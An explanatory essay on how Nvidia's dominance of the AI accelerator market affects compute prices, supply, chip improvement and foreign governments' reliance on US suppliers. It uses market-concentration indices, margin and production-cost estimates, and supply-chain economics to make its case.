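# How dependence on one AI chip supplier could slow AI scaling and provoke foreign governments

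## The market for AI chips and how its concentration is measured

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor designed for the arithmetic of training and running AI models, which mostly consists of multiplying large tables of numbers. An ordinary processor does a few of these operations at a time, while an accelerator does thousands. Peake's *AI Chip Architectures* cites a 2018 lecture in which the computer scientists John Hennessy and David Patterson reported that Google's first accelerator, the tensor processing unit (TPU), ran neural networks at 29 times the speed of an ordinary processor and with 80 times its energy efficiency. Accelerators from the Californian company Nvidia are called graphics processing units (GPUs) and were developed from chips for drawing video-game images. Nvidia now sells more AI computing power than its main rivals combined.

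Because of that position, the world may be getting less computing power for AI than it would if several comparable companies competed to supply it. Governments outside the United States may also be unwilling to rely on one American company for something they regard as essential.

### Who designs, makes and buys the chips

Nvidia designs its chips but owns no chip factories. It pays Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) to make them, and its American competitor AMD also uses TSMC. Some of Nvidia's largest customers also design custom chips for their own use. According to Epoch AI, a research group that estimates chip sales from company accounts and press reports, Google designs the overall architecture of its TPU, then the chip company Broadcom does the physical design and places the orders with TSMC. Epoch AI also reports that Amazon's subsidiary Annapurna Labs develops the Trainium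 chip with support from outside firms such as Marvell and Alchip. In China the main designer is Huawei. Since so many designers order from TSMC, a new designer can add competition without adding factory capacity.

The buyers are few as well. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, the largest cloud and internet companies or "hyperscalers", owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Citing Nvidia's disclosures, Epoch AI also reports that four or five customers bring in about half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their computing power from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Buyers this large can bargain and can afford to develop their own chips, so a given market share probably gives Nvidia less power over them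 than it would over thousands of small customers.

Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 is in the United States, about 10% is in China (including Chinese-made chips), and less than a fifth is in all other countries combined.

### Why developers keep needing more chips

AI developers improve their models partly by scaling, which means using more compute (calculation) to train and run them. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train a leading language model has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. A finished model also uses compute for every answer it gives, and researchers use more to test new ideas. Chip performance doesn't improve fivefold in a year, so developers have to use more chips.

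Counting chips of different speeds requires a common unit. Epoch AI uses the H100-equivalent, the capacity of one Nvidia H100, which was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. The conversion compares peak speeds in 8-bit operations, a low-precision form of arithmetic that AI developers now use widely. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so one million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit leaves out memory and the links between chips, which matter a great deal in practice. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* takes them into account and finds that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold.

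By this measure, total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. Epoch AI finds that sales of new capacity grew roughly sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, but only about 2.5-fold a year from 2024. It also sees some signs of a further slowdown, though they are not statistically significant. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in total capacity will gradually slow towards that rate.

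Leading developers have increased their compute faster than the world total by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI went from about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million two years later, when the world's chip companies had sold about 20 million. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15–20% of the AI compute then in operation. If they started from 20% and kept growing a third faster than the world total, they would use about 80% of it within five years. After that, their compute could grow only slightly faster than the world's chip supply. GPU rental prices rose about 30% between the start of 2026 and May, a sign of some pressure on supply.

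### The two claims in steps

The claim that dependence on Nvidia slows scaling runs like this:

1. Nvidia sells most of the world's AI chips, and many buyers have no close substitute.
2. Facing little competition, Nvidia can charge prices far above its costs, supply fewer chips than competing sellers would, and improve its chips more slowly.
3. A given budget then buys less compute, and the world's total grows more slowly than it would in a more competitive market.
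4. With less compute, developers make slower progress in AI.

"Slower" here means slower than in a more competitive market, which nobody can observe, so compute growth of 3.3-fold a year does not refute the claim. High prices and slower chip improvement would have different effects. If high prices left the world with a constant 10% less compute than it would otherwise have, AI developers would be about one month behind, because that is how long total compute takes to make up 10% at this growth rate. A shortfall of half would put them about seven months behind. Slower improvement in the chips themselves is potentially more serious, because the gap would widen every year.

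The political claim has a separate chain:

1. Because Nvidia dominates, companies and governments abroad rely on one American supplier for most of their AI compute.
2. The American government can limit or forbid Nvidia's exports, so this reliance also gives Washington power over them.
3. Foreign governments respond by investigating Nvidia, discouraging purchases of its chips or paying for alternatives.

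The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1945 that a large state can turn lopsided trade dependence into political power. *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026), an economic study of the AI supply chain, traces the idea to him. China, which produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in chips, provided a recent example in 2024 when it banned gallium exports to the United States.

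### How concentrated the market is

Competition authorities commonly measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squared percentage market shares of all sellers:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration by adding the squares of all firms' percentage market shares. A market with one seller has an index of 100² = 10,000, and a market with four equal sellers has an index of 4 × 25² = 2,500. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same concentration. US antitrust agencies consider a market highly concentrated if its index is above 1,800.

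Epoch AI's estimates for the last quarter of 2025, which Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* charted, are detailed enough to work out an index for AI chips:

| Designer | H100-equivalents sold | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | 65.5% | 4,290 |
| Google | 976,000 | 21.6% | 467 |
| AMD | 226,000 | 5.0% | 25 |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 4.9% | 24 |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 2.9% | 8 |
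| HHI | | | about 4,800 |

An index of 4,800 is close to what two equal firms would produce. The inputs are uncertain, and most of Epoch AI's ranges run from about a third below the central estimate to half above it. The estimates for Nvidia can at least be checked against a statement by its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who said that the company had shipped 4 million chips of its Hopper generation and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation outside China by October 2025. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.5 million.

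Other measures put Nvidia's share much higher. Akimitsu, using analysts' estimates for 2025, estimates that a single firm supplies about 86% of AI accelerators, which by itself implies an HHI of at least 7,400. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts mentions of chips in open AI papers and projects a 91% share for Nvidia in 2026, though this reflects the habits of researchers who publish more than where the computing power is.

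Much of the disagreement is about whether custom chips belong in the market. Excluding Google's and Amazon's chips from the table raises Nvidia's share to 89%. Measures of the world's total compute should include custom chips, since a TPU that Google uses itself still adds to the total. But a company that cannot get TPUs faces a market closer to the one without custom chips. This distinction is weakening because Google has begun to supply TPUs to other companies. Parekh (2026) reported in *AI: Google's TPU Moment* that in October 2026 OpenAI said it planned to buy TPUs and that Oracle became the first major cloud company besides Google to offer them.

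Google's volumes have grown too. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to about 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, roughly double Google's figure in the table. But a market growing 2.5-fold a year also doubles in nine months, so Google's share may have changed little.

In Epoch AI's data, Nvidia's share falls from 100% in 2022, but part of that fall is an artefact, because the estimates start in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the other designers. The 2022 data therefore includes no competitors to Nvidia, although Google already had TPUs in production in 2018. Shares are comparable only from 2024 onwards. The missing early chips may also slightly inflate the 3.3-fold growth rate.

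These numbers don't prove that Nvidia has market power. Akimitsu summarises the economist Carl Shapiro's argument that concentration can rise because an efficient company wins customers, so what matters is why it rose. Stages other than chip design are also concentrated. Akimitsu calculates an HHI of 4,174 for the fast memory in AI chips and 8,100 for the packaging step that joins the memory to the processor.

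American companies designed about 97% of the capacity in the table. If Google, AMD and Amazon took half of Nvidia's sales, buyers might well get better prices, but a government worried about depending on the United States would be no better off.

### What Nvidia earns

In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion, 103% more than a year earlier, and a net profit of $65.3 billion. Data-centre products brought in $107.6 billion of that revenue, compared with $15 billion in the whole financial year that ended in January 2023. Hyperscalers accounted for $60.1 billion of the latest quarter's data-centre sales, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing. Nvidia expects revenue of about $130 billion in the following quarter, assuming no sales of data-centre computing chips to China.

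Its gross margin was 74.8%. Gross margin is the share of a product's price left after the direct cost of making it:

gross margin = (price − direct cost) / price

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's B200 chip costs about $6,400 to make. At a price of $32,000 the margin would be 80%, and at $25,600 it would be 75%. Epoch AI worked backwards from assumed margins to get these prices, so they only illustrate how margin relates to price. When margins are this high, a small difference in margin means a large difference in price, and going from 80% to 75% cuts the price by a fifth.

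Gross margin excludes the cost of research and design, which a chip designer also has to recover. But Nvidia's total operating expenses, including research, were only $9.2 billion in the quarter, or 8% of revenue. A company with market power would be expected to earn profits this large, but a shortage could also produce them, and Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* reports that demand still exceeds supply. Nvidia forecasts a lower gross margin of 71–72% for the next quarter, which still means a price about three and a half times direct cost.

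### How far AI progress depends on compute

Even if Nvidia's dominance holds back compute, the harm to AI progress depends on how much that progress relies on compute. The other main source of progress is better algorithms, which get more out of the same hardware. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some more capable than any earlier model, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Yet Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

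Outside estimates vary widely. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* finds that the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about sixfold each year. Training compute grows fivefold each year, so compute growth and efficiency gains contribute nearly equally to progress. Because the rates multiply, their logarithms add, and compute's share is ln 5 / (ln 5 + ln 6), or 47%.

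Compute's estimated share of AI progress depends a good deal on the estimate for algorithms. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) compares an older estimate of threefold algorithmic progress a year with a new one of 16- to 60-fold. The same calculation puts compute's share at 59% with the older estimate and between 28% and 37% with the new one. The high figures describe how quickly the compute needed to match a level that other models have already reached falls, and progress at the frontier may be slower. On the other hand, Kaplan says that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models have typically been too high, so calculations that rely on such estimates may overstate compute's share.

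Any such split also misses that researchers need compute to find better algorithms. They have ideas, and then they must run experiments to learn which ones work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this in which

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

With the same researchers and 10% less compute for experiments, algorithms would improve about 5% more slowly. The exponents are one modeller's assumption, so the 5% is only a rough guide. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) includes a similar link in its forecasts of how long a task AI agents can complete, with spending on compute also leading to better algorithms. In such a model, a chip shortage slows AI through both smaller training runs and fewer experiments. Kaplan's two statements are therefore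 compatible, because algorithms can account for most of the recent gains while the search for better ones still depends on chips.

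## How one supplier's prices and scarce factory capacity limit the compute money buys

### From margin to compute

About three quarters of what Nvidia's customers pay is gross profit. To work out how much compute this costs them, let c be the direct cost of making a chip, m the gross margin and p the price. Rearranging the formula for gross margin gives

p = c / (1 − m)

Cutting the margin from 75% to 50% halves the price, from four times the unit cost to twice the unit cost.

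Buyers also have to pay for buildings, power supply, cooling and cabling, so halving the price of chips doesn't double what they can afford. If chips make up a share s of a data centre's cost, and their price falls to a fraction r of its old level, a fixed budget buys

1 / (1 − s + s × r)

times as much compute. If chips are half of the cost and their price halves, this is 1 / 0.75, or 33% more compute. At growth of 3.3-fold a year, the world's compute takes ln 1.33 / ln 3.3 = 0.24 years to grow by that much. Buyers who pay the higher price would therefore reach any given amount of compute about three months later.

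The delay stays at three months as long as the margin is constant. Growth slows only while the margin is rising, and Nvidia's reported margin rose from 73.4% in the quarter that ended in October 2025 to 74.8% a year later. The shortfall could still compound if AI companies bought new chips mainly with income from old ones, because having less compute would leave them less money to buy more. Outside investors pay for much of the current construction, so chip purchases depend less on that income.

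Half is an illustrative share, but the actual share can be roughly estimated. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Reportedly Eyes More Than 15% Price Hikes for Vera Rubin* (2026) relays a press estimate that a 15% rise in server prices adds at least $5 billion to the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre, which implies about $33 billion of servers. OpenAI announced plans for seven gigawatts of data centres at a little over $400 billion, or $57 billion per gigawatt, so servers would be nearly 60% of the total. TrendForce also cites Morgan Stanley figures showing that GPUs have gone from more than 80% of an AI server's cost to about half that share in next-generation systems. Chips would then be between a quarter and a half of the cost of a data centre. Nvidia also profits from other server parts, so its margin applies to somewhat more of the cost than the GPUs alone.

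The 50% margin is arbitrary too, but Nvidia's accounts give a lower limit. Its direct costs and operating expenses came to $38.3 billion in the latest quarter, on revenue of $115.8 billion. It would have broken even at a third of its actual prices, with a gross margin of about 24%. Competition would probably not push prices that low, because each competing designer would have to pay for its own research.

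| Chips' share of data-centre cost | Margin falls from 75% to | Extra compute for the same budget | Equivalent delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 50% | 14% | 1.3 months |
| 25% | 24% | 20% | 1.8 months |
| 50% | 50% | 33% | 2.9 months |
| 50% | 24% | 50% | 4.1 months |

Even the most extreme case comes to about four months. All four assume that factories could make the extra chips.

### What a B200 costs to make

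The cost c in these formulas is a trade secret, but outsiders can estimate it from the parts. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* gives this breakdown for one of the main chips in Nvidia's Blackwell generation:

| Component | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | $2,900 |
| Advanced packaging | $1,100 |
| Memory and processors lost in failed packaging | $1,000 |
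| Processor dies | $900 |
| Other parts and assembly (the remainder) | about $500 |

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacks of memory chips beside the processor that feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. Advanced packaging joins the memory and the processor into one unit. The processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating, account for less than 15% of the cost.

Few of the underlying prices are public, so Epoch AI assigned a range to each uncertain quantity, drew values from all the ranges at random many times and added up the cost each time. It assumed, for example, that memory costs $14 to $17 per gigabyte and that 65–95% of packages pass their final test. When a package fails, the memory and dies inside it are lost as well. That loss is one of the least certain items and could be from $420 to $1,700. Epoch AI had no unit price for packaging, so it estimated how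 much of TSMC's packaging revenue came from Nvidia and divided this by the number of Blackwell chips. TechRadar reported a separate estimate by the investment firm Raymond James, which put the cost of the B200 at more than $6,000, close to Epoch AI's estimate, and that of the older H100 at $3,320.

TechRadar also reports that Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang said a Blackwell chip would sell for $30,000 to $40,000. At those prices, a production cost of $6,400 leaves a margin of 79–84%. Nvidia's reported company-wide margin is lower, at 75%. Epoch AI explains that most Blackwell revenue comes from boards, trays and whole racks, on which Nvidia probably earns a lower margin than on the chip alone. The $6,400 also leaves out research, software and networking. The company-wide margin is therefore the better guide to what buyers pay above cost.

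The estimate also predates much of the recent rise in memory prices. If memory cost twice as much and nothing else changed, a B200 would cost about $10,000 to make, including the added cost of memory lost in failed packages. At the $37,000 price in Epoch AI's sales data, the chip's margin would fall from 83% to 73%.

### Nvidia's prices and Google's costs

The same sales data allow a comparison between designers. Dividing Epoch AI's figure for the price of each chip by its capacity in H100-equivalents gives the following:

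| Chip | Price or cost per chip | H100-equivalents per chip | Dollars per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | $25,000 | 1.00 | $25,000 |
| Nvidia B300 | $43,000 | 2.53 | $17,000 |
| Nvidia B200 | $37,000 | 2.53 | $14,600 |
| AMD MI355X | $27,500 | 2.54 | $10,800 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | $4,000 | 0.67 | $5,900 |
| Google TPU v7 | $11,700 | 2.33 | $5,000 |
| Google TPU v6e | $4,100 | 0.93 | $4,400 |

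An H100 costs nearly six times as much per unit of compute as a TPU v6e, but Nvidia's markup explains only part of this. The H100 is an older design, which Nvidia began selling in 2022, while the v6e appears in the data only from 2024. For Nvidia's newer B200, the gap is a little over threefold. Another reason is that Epoch AI derives its TPU estimates from the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies the chips to Google, so they probably show what Google pays rather than a selling price. If so, they leave out Google's design work and any profit it would want on a sale. Finally, the H100-equivalent leaves out memory, the most expensive part of a chip, so a chip with little memory looks cheap.

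AMD is a better comparison because it sells chips to the same customers as Nvidia. Its MI355X costs about a quarter less per H100-equivalent than the B200. This discount doesn't show what a competitive price would be either, because AMD sets its prices with Nvidia's in mind and buyers may pay extra for Nvidia's software.

Google's compute is cheap mainly because Google avoids Nvidia's margin, not because its chips are cheaper to make. A B200 costs Nvidia about $6,400 to produce. That is about $2,500 per H100-equivalent, roughly half of what Google seems to pay for the same amount of compute from TPUs. If chips are half of a data centre's cost at B200 prices, Google could get almost 50% more compute from the same budget by using its TPU v7, before counting its design costs. Nvidia's prices therefore limit compute most for companies that have no chip of their own and cannot buy or rent Google's.

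### Would cheaper chips mean more chips?

High prices reduce the world's compute only if lower prices would lead to more chips. Suppose a chip costs $8,000 to make and sells for $32,000, a margin of 75%, and buyers want 10 million a year at that price and 15 million at half of it. Halving the price would increase the world's compute only if factories could make more than 10 million chips a year.

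If factories can make 15 million chips but Nvidia orders only 10 million to keep the price up, its margin is a monopoly markup. Competing designers would order the other 5 million, and the world would have 50% more new compute.

Factories might instead be able to make only 10 million chips. If Nvidia halved its price, buyers would save $160 billion and try to order 5 million more chips than factories could make. The world would get no extra compute until factories expanded. Even with many competing designers, the price would stay near $32,000, because at any lower price buyers would want more chips than exist. The designers would bid against one another for memory and packaging until most of the profit went to the memory and packaging suppliers. Economists call this profit a scarcity rent, a payment above cost that exists because supply cannot expand.

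The margin is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires evidence on whether Nvidia holds back supply it could obtain. Recent statements suggest that it doesn't. In August 2026 the company forecast revenue growth of 70% and demand growth of 100% for the financial year ending in January 2028 (Gerut 2026, *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast*). Huang said that growth would be higher without supply constraints. In November Nvidia raised its revenue growth forecast to 75% (Wheatley 2026, *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*). If demand doubles and supply grows by 75%, Nvidia will meet about 88% of demand.

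The chip shortage could be smaller than it appears, because Nvidia has an interest in telling investors that demand exceeds supply, and customers who expect rationing may order more than they need. But Nvidia has greatly increased its orders from suppliers, which a company trying to restrict output would have little reason to do.

If customers want more chips than Nvidia can deliver at current prices, those prices are below the level that would balance supply and demand. Nvidia then collects part of the scarcity rent, and the customers who receive chips get the rest. A price cut would lengthen the queue, and Nvidia would still decide who gets chips first. While such a shortage lasts, the delays in the first table greatly overstate what cheaper chips would achieve, because the gain from a lower price depends on spare factory capacity.

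### Memory and packaging

Very few companies control the steps where capacity is scarce. TSMC does about 90% of advanced packaging, which accounts for Akimitsu's HHI of 8,100. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make essentially all high-bandwidth memory. The largest of the three has about 57% of that market, whose HHI of 4,174 is equivalent to that of a market split among 2.4 equal firms.

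Processor dies have been much less of a constraint than packaging. At $17,000 per wafer, the disc of silicon from which a factory cuts dies, and $900 of dies per B200 chip, one wafer supplies about 19 chips. The 5 million Blackwell chips at the top of Epoch AI's range would therefore need about 265,000 wafers. That is about 11% of the 2.4 million wafers that Epoch AI estimates factories worldwide made with that generation of technology in 2025. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia used 63–70% of the capacity for CoWoS, the TSMC packaging process that nearly all advanced AI chips need.

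TSMC has expanded this capacity quickly. According to analysts' figures collected by Epoch AI, it rose from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 35,000–40,000 a year later and 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025, and is expected to reach 90,000–110,000 by the end of 2026. Taking the middle of each range, capacity grew 2.6-fold in 2024 and 1.9-fold in 2025, and would grow 1.4-fold in 2026. The growth rate is falling because the yearly increase is about the same in 2025 and 2026, at roughly 30,000 wafers a month. For sales of compute to keep growing 2.5-fold a year, each packaged wafer would have to carry much more computing power than before.

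Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of spending on AI chip components rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025, while packaging's share fell from 19% to 15%. If only memory's own cost is uncertain, the ranges for memory's share are 48–56% and 60–67%, so the rise is clear. The ranges overlap only if the errors in all the other components also fall in the least favourable direction. Total spending on components grew from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and memory accounted for about $20 billion of the increase.

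This share determines how much memory prices affect the cost of a chip. Akimitsu explains that when an input's price rises by 1%, the product's cost rises by 1% times the input's share of that cost. Gallium is a negligible part of a chip's cost, so even a large rise in its price hardly affects the total. Memory makes up 63% of the cost of components, so a 10% rise in its price adds 6.3% to that cost.

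In August 2026, *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%* (Ford and King, 2026) reported that servers with Nvidia chips would in many cases cost over 15% more from early 2027. The increases cover Blackwell systems and Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation. Ford and King attribute them to soaring memory costs and see them as a sign of the memory makers' bargaining power. If servers make up nearly 60% of a data centre's cost, a 15% increase means the same budget buys about 8% less compute, which would delay scaling by less than a month. More increases may follow, since TrendForce expects contract prices for server memory to rise every quarter until the second half of 2027, though more slowly over time.

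Nvidia's response to higher costs is another clue to what kind of margin it earns. If it sold a fixed number of chips at the highest price buyers would accept, higher costs would reduce its profit but not change the price, whereas a monopolist free to choose its output would raise the price. Nvidia seems to be absorbing some of the increase and passing on the rest. Gerut reports that its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, expected the gross margin to fall to 71–72% in the quarter ending in January 2027 and then settle at 72–73% as price increases took effect. The fund manager Bill Birmingham puts those increases at about 15%.

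Suppose Nvidia raises all its prices by 15% and its gross margin falls from 75% to 72.5%. A product that sold for $100 and cost $25 to make would then sell for $115 and cost about $32. Gross profit would rise from $75 to $83, so higher costs would account for less than half of the price increase. The extra profit looks like a sign of market power, though Nvidia could have raised prices this much without higher costs if it had been charging less than buyers were willing to pay. Rising memory costs would then have been the occasion for the increase. A memory shortage that limits chip supply would also raise the price buyers will accept.

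### Markups along the supply chain

When several companies in a supply chain have market power, each adds a markup to a price that already includes the markups of those before it. Akimitsu credits the economist Joseph Spengler with showing in 1950 that a chain of monopolies sells less, at a higher price, than one company that owned the whole chain would. This effect is called double marginalisation.

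Suppose a chip costs $4,000 in total to make, nobody will pay $40,000 or more for it, and each $1,000 cut below that price brings in orders for another million chips. With this demand, a monopolist earns most by setting its price halfway between its cost and $40,000. A single company that made both the memory and the chip would therefore charge $22,000 and sell 18 million chips.

If the company were split in two, the memory maker would charge Nvidia $22,000, assuming for simplicity that the memory maker bears the whole $4,000 production cost. Nvidia would treat that price as its own cost and charge $31,000, halfway between $22,000 and $40,000. A cloud company with a monopoly on renting out chips would add a third markup in the same way.

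| Monopolists in the chain | Final price | Chips sold |
|---|---|---|
| None | $4,000 | 36 million |
| One | $22,000 | 18 million |
| Two | $31,000 | 9 million |
| Three | $35,500 | 4.5 million |

In the two-monopolist case, sales would double if competition between chip designers removed Nvidia's markup. The price would still be $22,000, more than five times the cost, and the memory maker would take all the profit. So ending Nvidia's dominance would not bring prices close to cost while its suppliers kept their market power.

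Real markups probably add up to less than in the example. Three companies sell high-bandwidth memory, and competition limits what each can charge. The cloud market is even less concentrated, with an HHI of 1,410 in Akimitsu's data. The two monopolists in the example would also earn a third more in total if they acted as one company, so they have good reason to agree on quantities as well as prices. Nvidia's long-term contracts with its suppliers may have this effect. While factories are at full capacity, extra markups cannot reduce the number of chips further and only change who gets the scarcity rent.

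### Do Nvidia's advance orders add capacity or take it from rivals?

Nvidia's commitments to buy supplies and capacity rose from $119 billion to $279 billion in the quarter ending in July 2026, according to Gerut, and reached $390 billion the next quarter, according to secwatch.observer. If revenue grows as forecast to more than $700 billion in the financial year ending in January 2028, the $390 billion would cover about two years of direct costs. Kress attributed the jump to $279 billion to rising memory costs, so part of the increase reflects higher prices rather than greater volume.

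Orders of this size can speed up expansion. A memory maker that builds a factory risks finding that demand has fallen by the time it opens, and a binding order moves much of that risk to Nvidia. High margins also make Nvidia more willing to take it. A standard model of ordering under uncertainty weighs the profit lost when the seller has too few chips (p − c) against the cost wasted when it has too many (c). The best order is large enough to cover demand with a probability of

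(p − c) / p

which is simply the gross margin. At a margin of 75%, Nvidia should order enough to cover demand three times out of four. A designer with a margin of 50% should cover it only half the time. On the other hand, Nvidia plans to sell at higher prices than competing designers would, and at those prices there is less demand to cover. Theory alone therefore can't settle whether Nvidia orders more or less than a competitive industry would.

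In the short run, orders mainly affect who gets the existing output. Ford and King report that memory makers have been increasing production but still haven't caught up with demand. They say Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta can reduce their reliance on Nvidia only if they can get enough memory for their own chips. According to Gerut, the portfolio manager John Belton thinks Nvidia secured its share early, through long-term agreements with memory suppliers at locked-in prices. If rivals have to pay more for the remaining memory, they will find it harder to undercut Nvidia.

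Economists call it foreclosure when a company uses its control of a scarce input to shut out rivals. Akimitsu draws on Patrick Rey and Jean Tirole's analysis of how the owner of a bottleneck can do this. Nvidia doesn't own the factories, but reserving most of their output could have a similar effect. Its 63–70% share of packaging capacity is close to its 65.5% share of the compute sold in late 2025, so it does not seem to have been reserving much more than it used. But the shares could also match if Nvidia were shutting rivals out, because a rival that can't get packaging can't sell chips. The doubling of Google's TPU volumes by the third quarter of 2026 is better evidence against severe foreclosure, because it required a great deal of memory and packaging.

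Scarce factory capacity went to waste in at least one case. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report that Nvidia held about 700,000 H200 chips in stock at the end of 2025, probably meant for China once exports were approved. An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent, so the stock equaled nearly 25% of the computing power Nvidia sold that quarter. The memory and packaging in those chips could have gone into chips that were in use.

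Which chip company gets the capacity has little direct effect on the world's total compute, as long as competing chips deliver similar computing power from the same memory and packaging. The larger risk is to later competition, because rivals that cannot grow now may be too small to push prices down when the shortage ends.

### Do Nvidia's profits return to buyers?

Nvidia's high prices may only slightly reduce the compute developers can obtain if the company invests its profits back in the developers who buy or rent its chips. Fortune (2025) described an early deal in which Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic and Microsoft up to $5 billion, while Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Critics call such deals circular because some of the money comes back to Nvidia as orders for chips.

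The sums have since grown. Gerut reports that by August 2026 Nvidia had announced investments of nearly $50 billion in leading AI developers. It had also given guarantees that could cost it up to $108.5 billion, nearly all for a data-centre campus in Ohio that will house Nvidia systems leased to OpenAI. In November, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) put Nvidia's total commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion. Subtracting the supplier commitments leaves about $150 billion for customers. Kress denied that this support was circular financing, arguing that AI developers have customers and technology and lack only compute.

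The investments in developers are still small compared with what buyers pay Nvidia. If Nvidia had charged half as much for the data-centre products it sold in the latest quarter, its customers would have saved $54 billion, more than all of the announced investments combined. In the same quarter, Nvidia returned $28.1 billion to shareholders through share buybacks and dividends.

A developer that receives $10 billion from Nvidia gives up shares in return. If those shares are worth $10 billion, the investment doesn't make its chips any cheaper. The developer benefits mainly if it couldn't have raised the money elsewhere on similar terms. The money also doesn't reach everyone who pays Nvidia's high prices. Nvidia chooses which developers to support, while hyperscalers accounted for more than half of its latest data-centre revenue.

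Guarantees could do more to expand compute, because they make it easier for young companies to borrow. Nvidia promises some smaller cloud providers that it will pay for a minimum part of a data centre's capacity. In exchange it receives a share of their rental income above that level, so in Kress's words "we get paid twice". The guarantee can get a data centre built that banks would not otherwise have financed, but Nvidia's share adds to the price of compute. While memory and packaging are sold out, the chips for that data centre must come from another buyer's supply.

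## Whether a dominant supplier improves its chips more slowly

A dominant supplier could also slow the growth of compute by improving its chips more slowly, which would matter more in the long run than high prices. Economists have long disagreed about whether a company without strong rivals has more or less reason to improve its products.

### Why a monopolist might innovate less, or more

The best-known argument that a dominant supplier has less incentive to innovate comes from *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962), which compares what an invention is worth to a monopolist and to an inventor who licenses it to competing producers. If a monopolist already earns a profit P and an invention would raise it to P′, the monopolist gains only P′ − P. An inventor with no existing business to lose can gain all of P′, provided that the invention cuts costs enough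 that the old method can no longer compete. Economists call this the replacement effect, because the monopolist's new profit replaces one it was already earning.

The gap remains for smaller inventions. In the earlier example of a chip that costs $4,000 to make, competing producers sell 36 million chips and a monopolist sells 18 million. Suppose an inventor finds a way to make the chip for $3,000. The inventor can charge the competing producers a royalty of $1,000 a chip and collect $36 billion. The lower cost raises the monopolist's profit from $324 billion to about $342 billion, a gain of about $18 billion. The monopolist gains about half as much because it makes about half as many chips.

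Arrow's argument applies only partly to Nvidia. He defined a monopoly by barriers that stop anyone else from inventing, and considered a temporary monopoly that newcomers can challenge to be closer to competition. Google and AMD already design chips that compete with Nvidia's. Arrow also wrote about cheaper ways to make the same product, whereas chip designers mostly sell better products. *Product Innovation Incentives*, a later theoretical paper, shows that a monopolist can gain more from a new product than a firm with competitors would. A monopolist selling both the old and new products can keep the old one's price up, while a rival selling the old product would cut its price to keep customers.

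Schumpeter argued in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942) that large companies with some protection from competition drive most progress. Investing in a new technology is risky, and a company that expects immediate imitation may never recover its costs. The prospect of very large profits also draws money into untried fields. Schumpeter thought that a monopoly was "no cushion to sleep on", because a competitor with a new technology could destroy it. His example was the Aluminum Company of America, then the only US producer. Between 1890 and 1929 the price of aluminum fell by 91% after adjusting for inflation, or about 6% a year. This shows that a monopoly can coexist with rapid progress, but not whether competing producers would have progressed more slowly.

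Nvidia hardly needs its current margin to pay for research, since it returned about three times its total operating expenses to shareholders in the latest quarter. The prospect of such profits may still speed up progress by attracting other companies and investors to AI chips.

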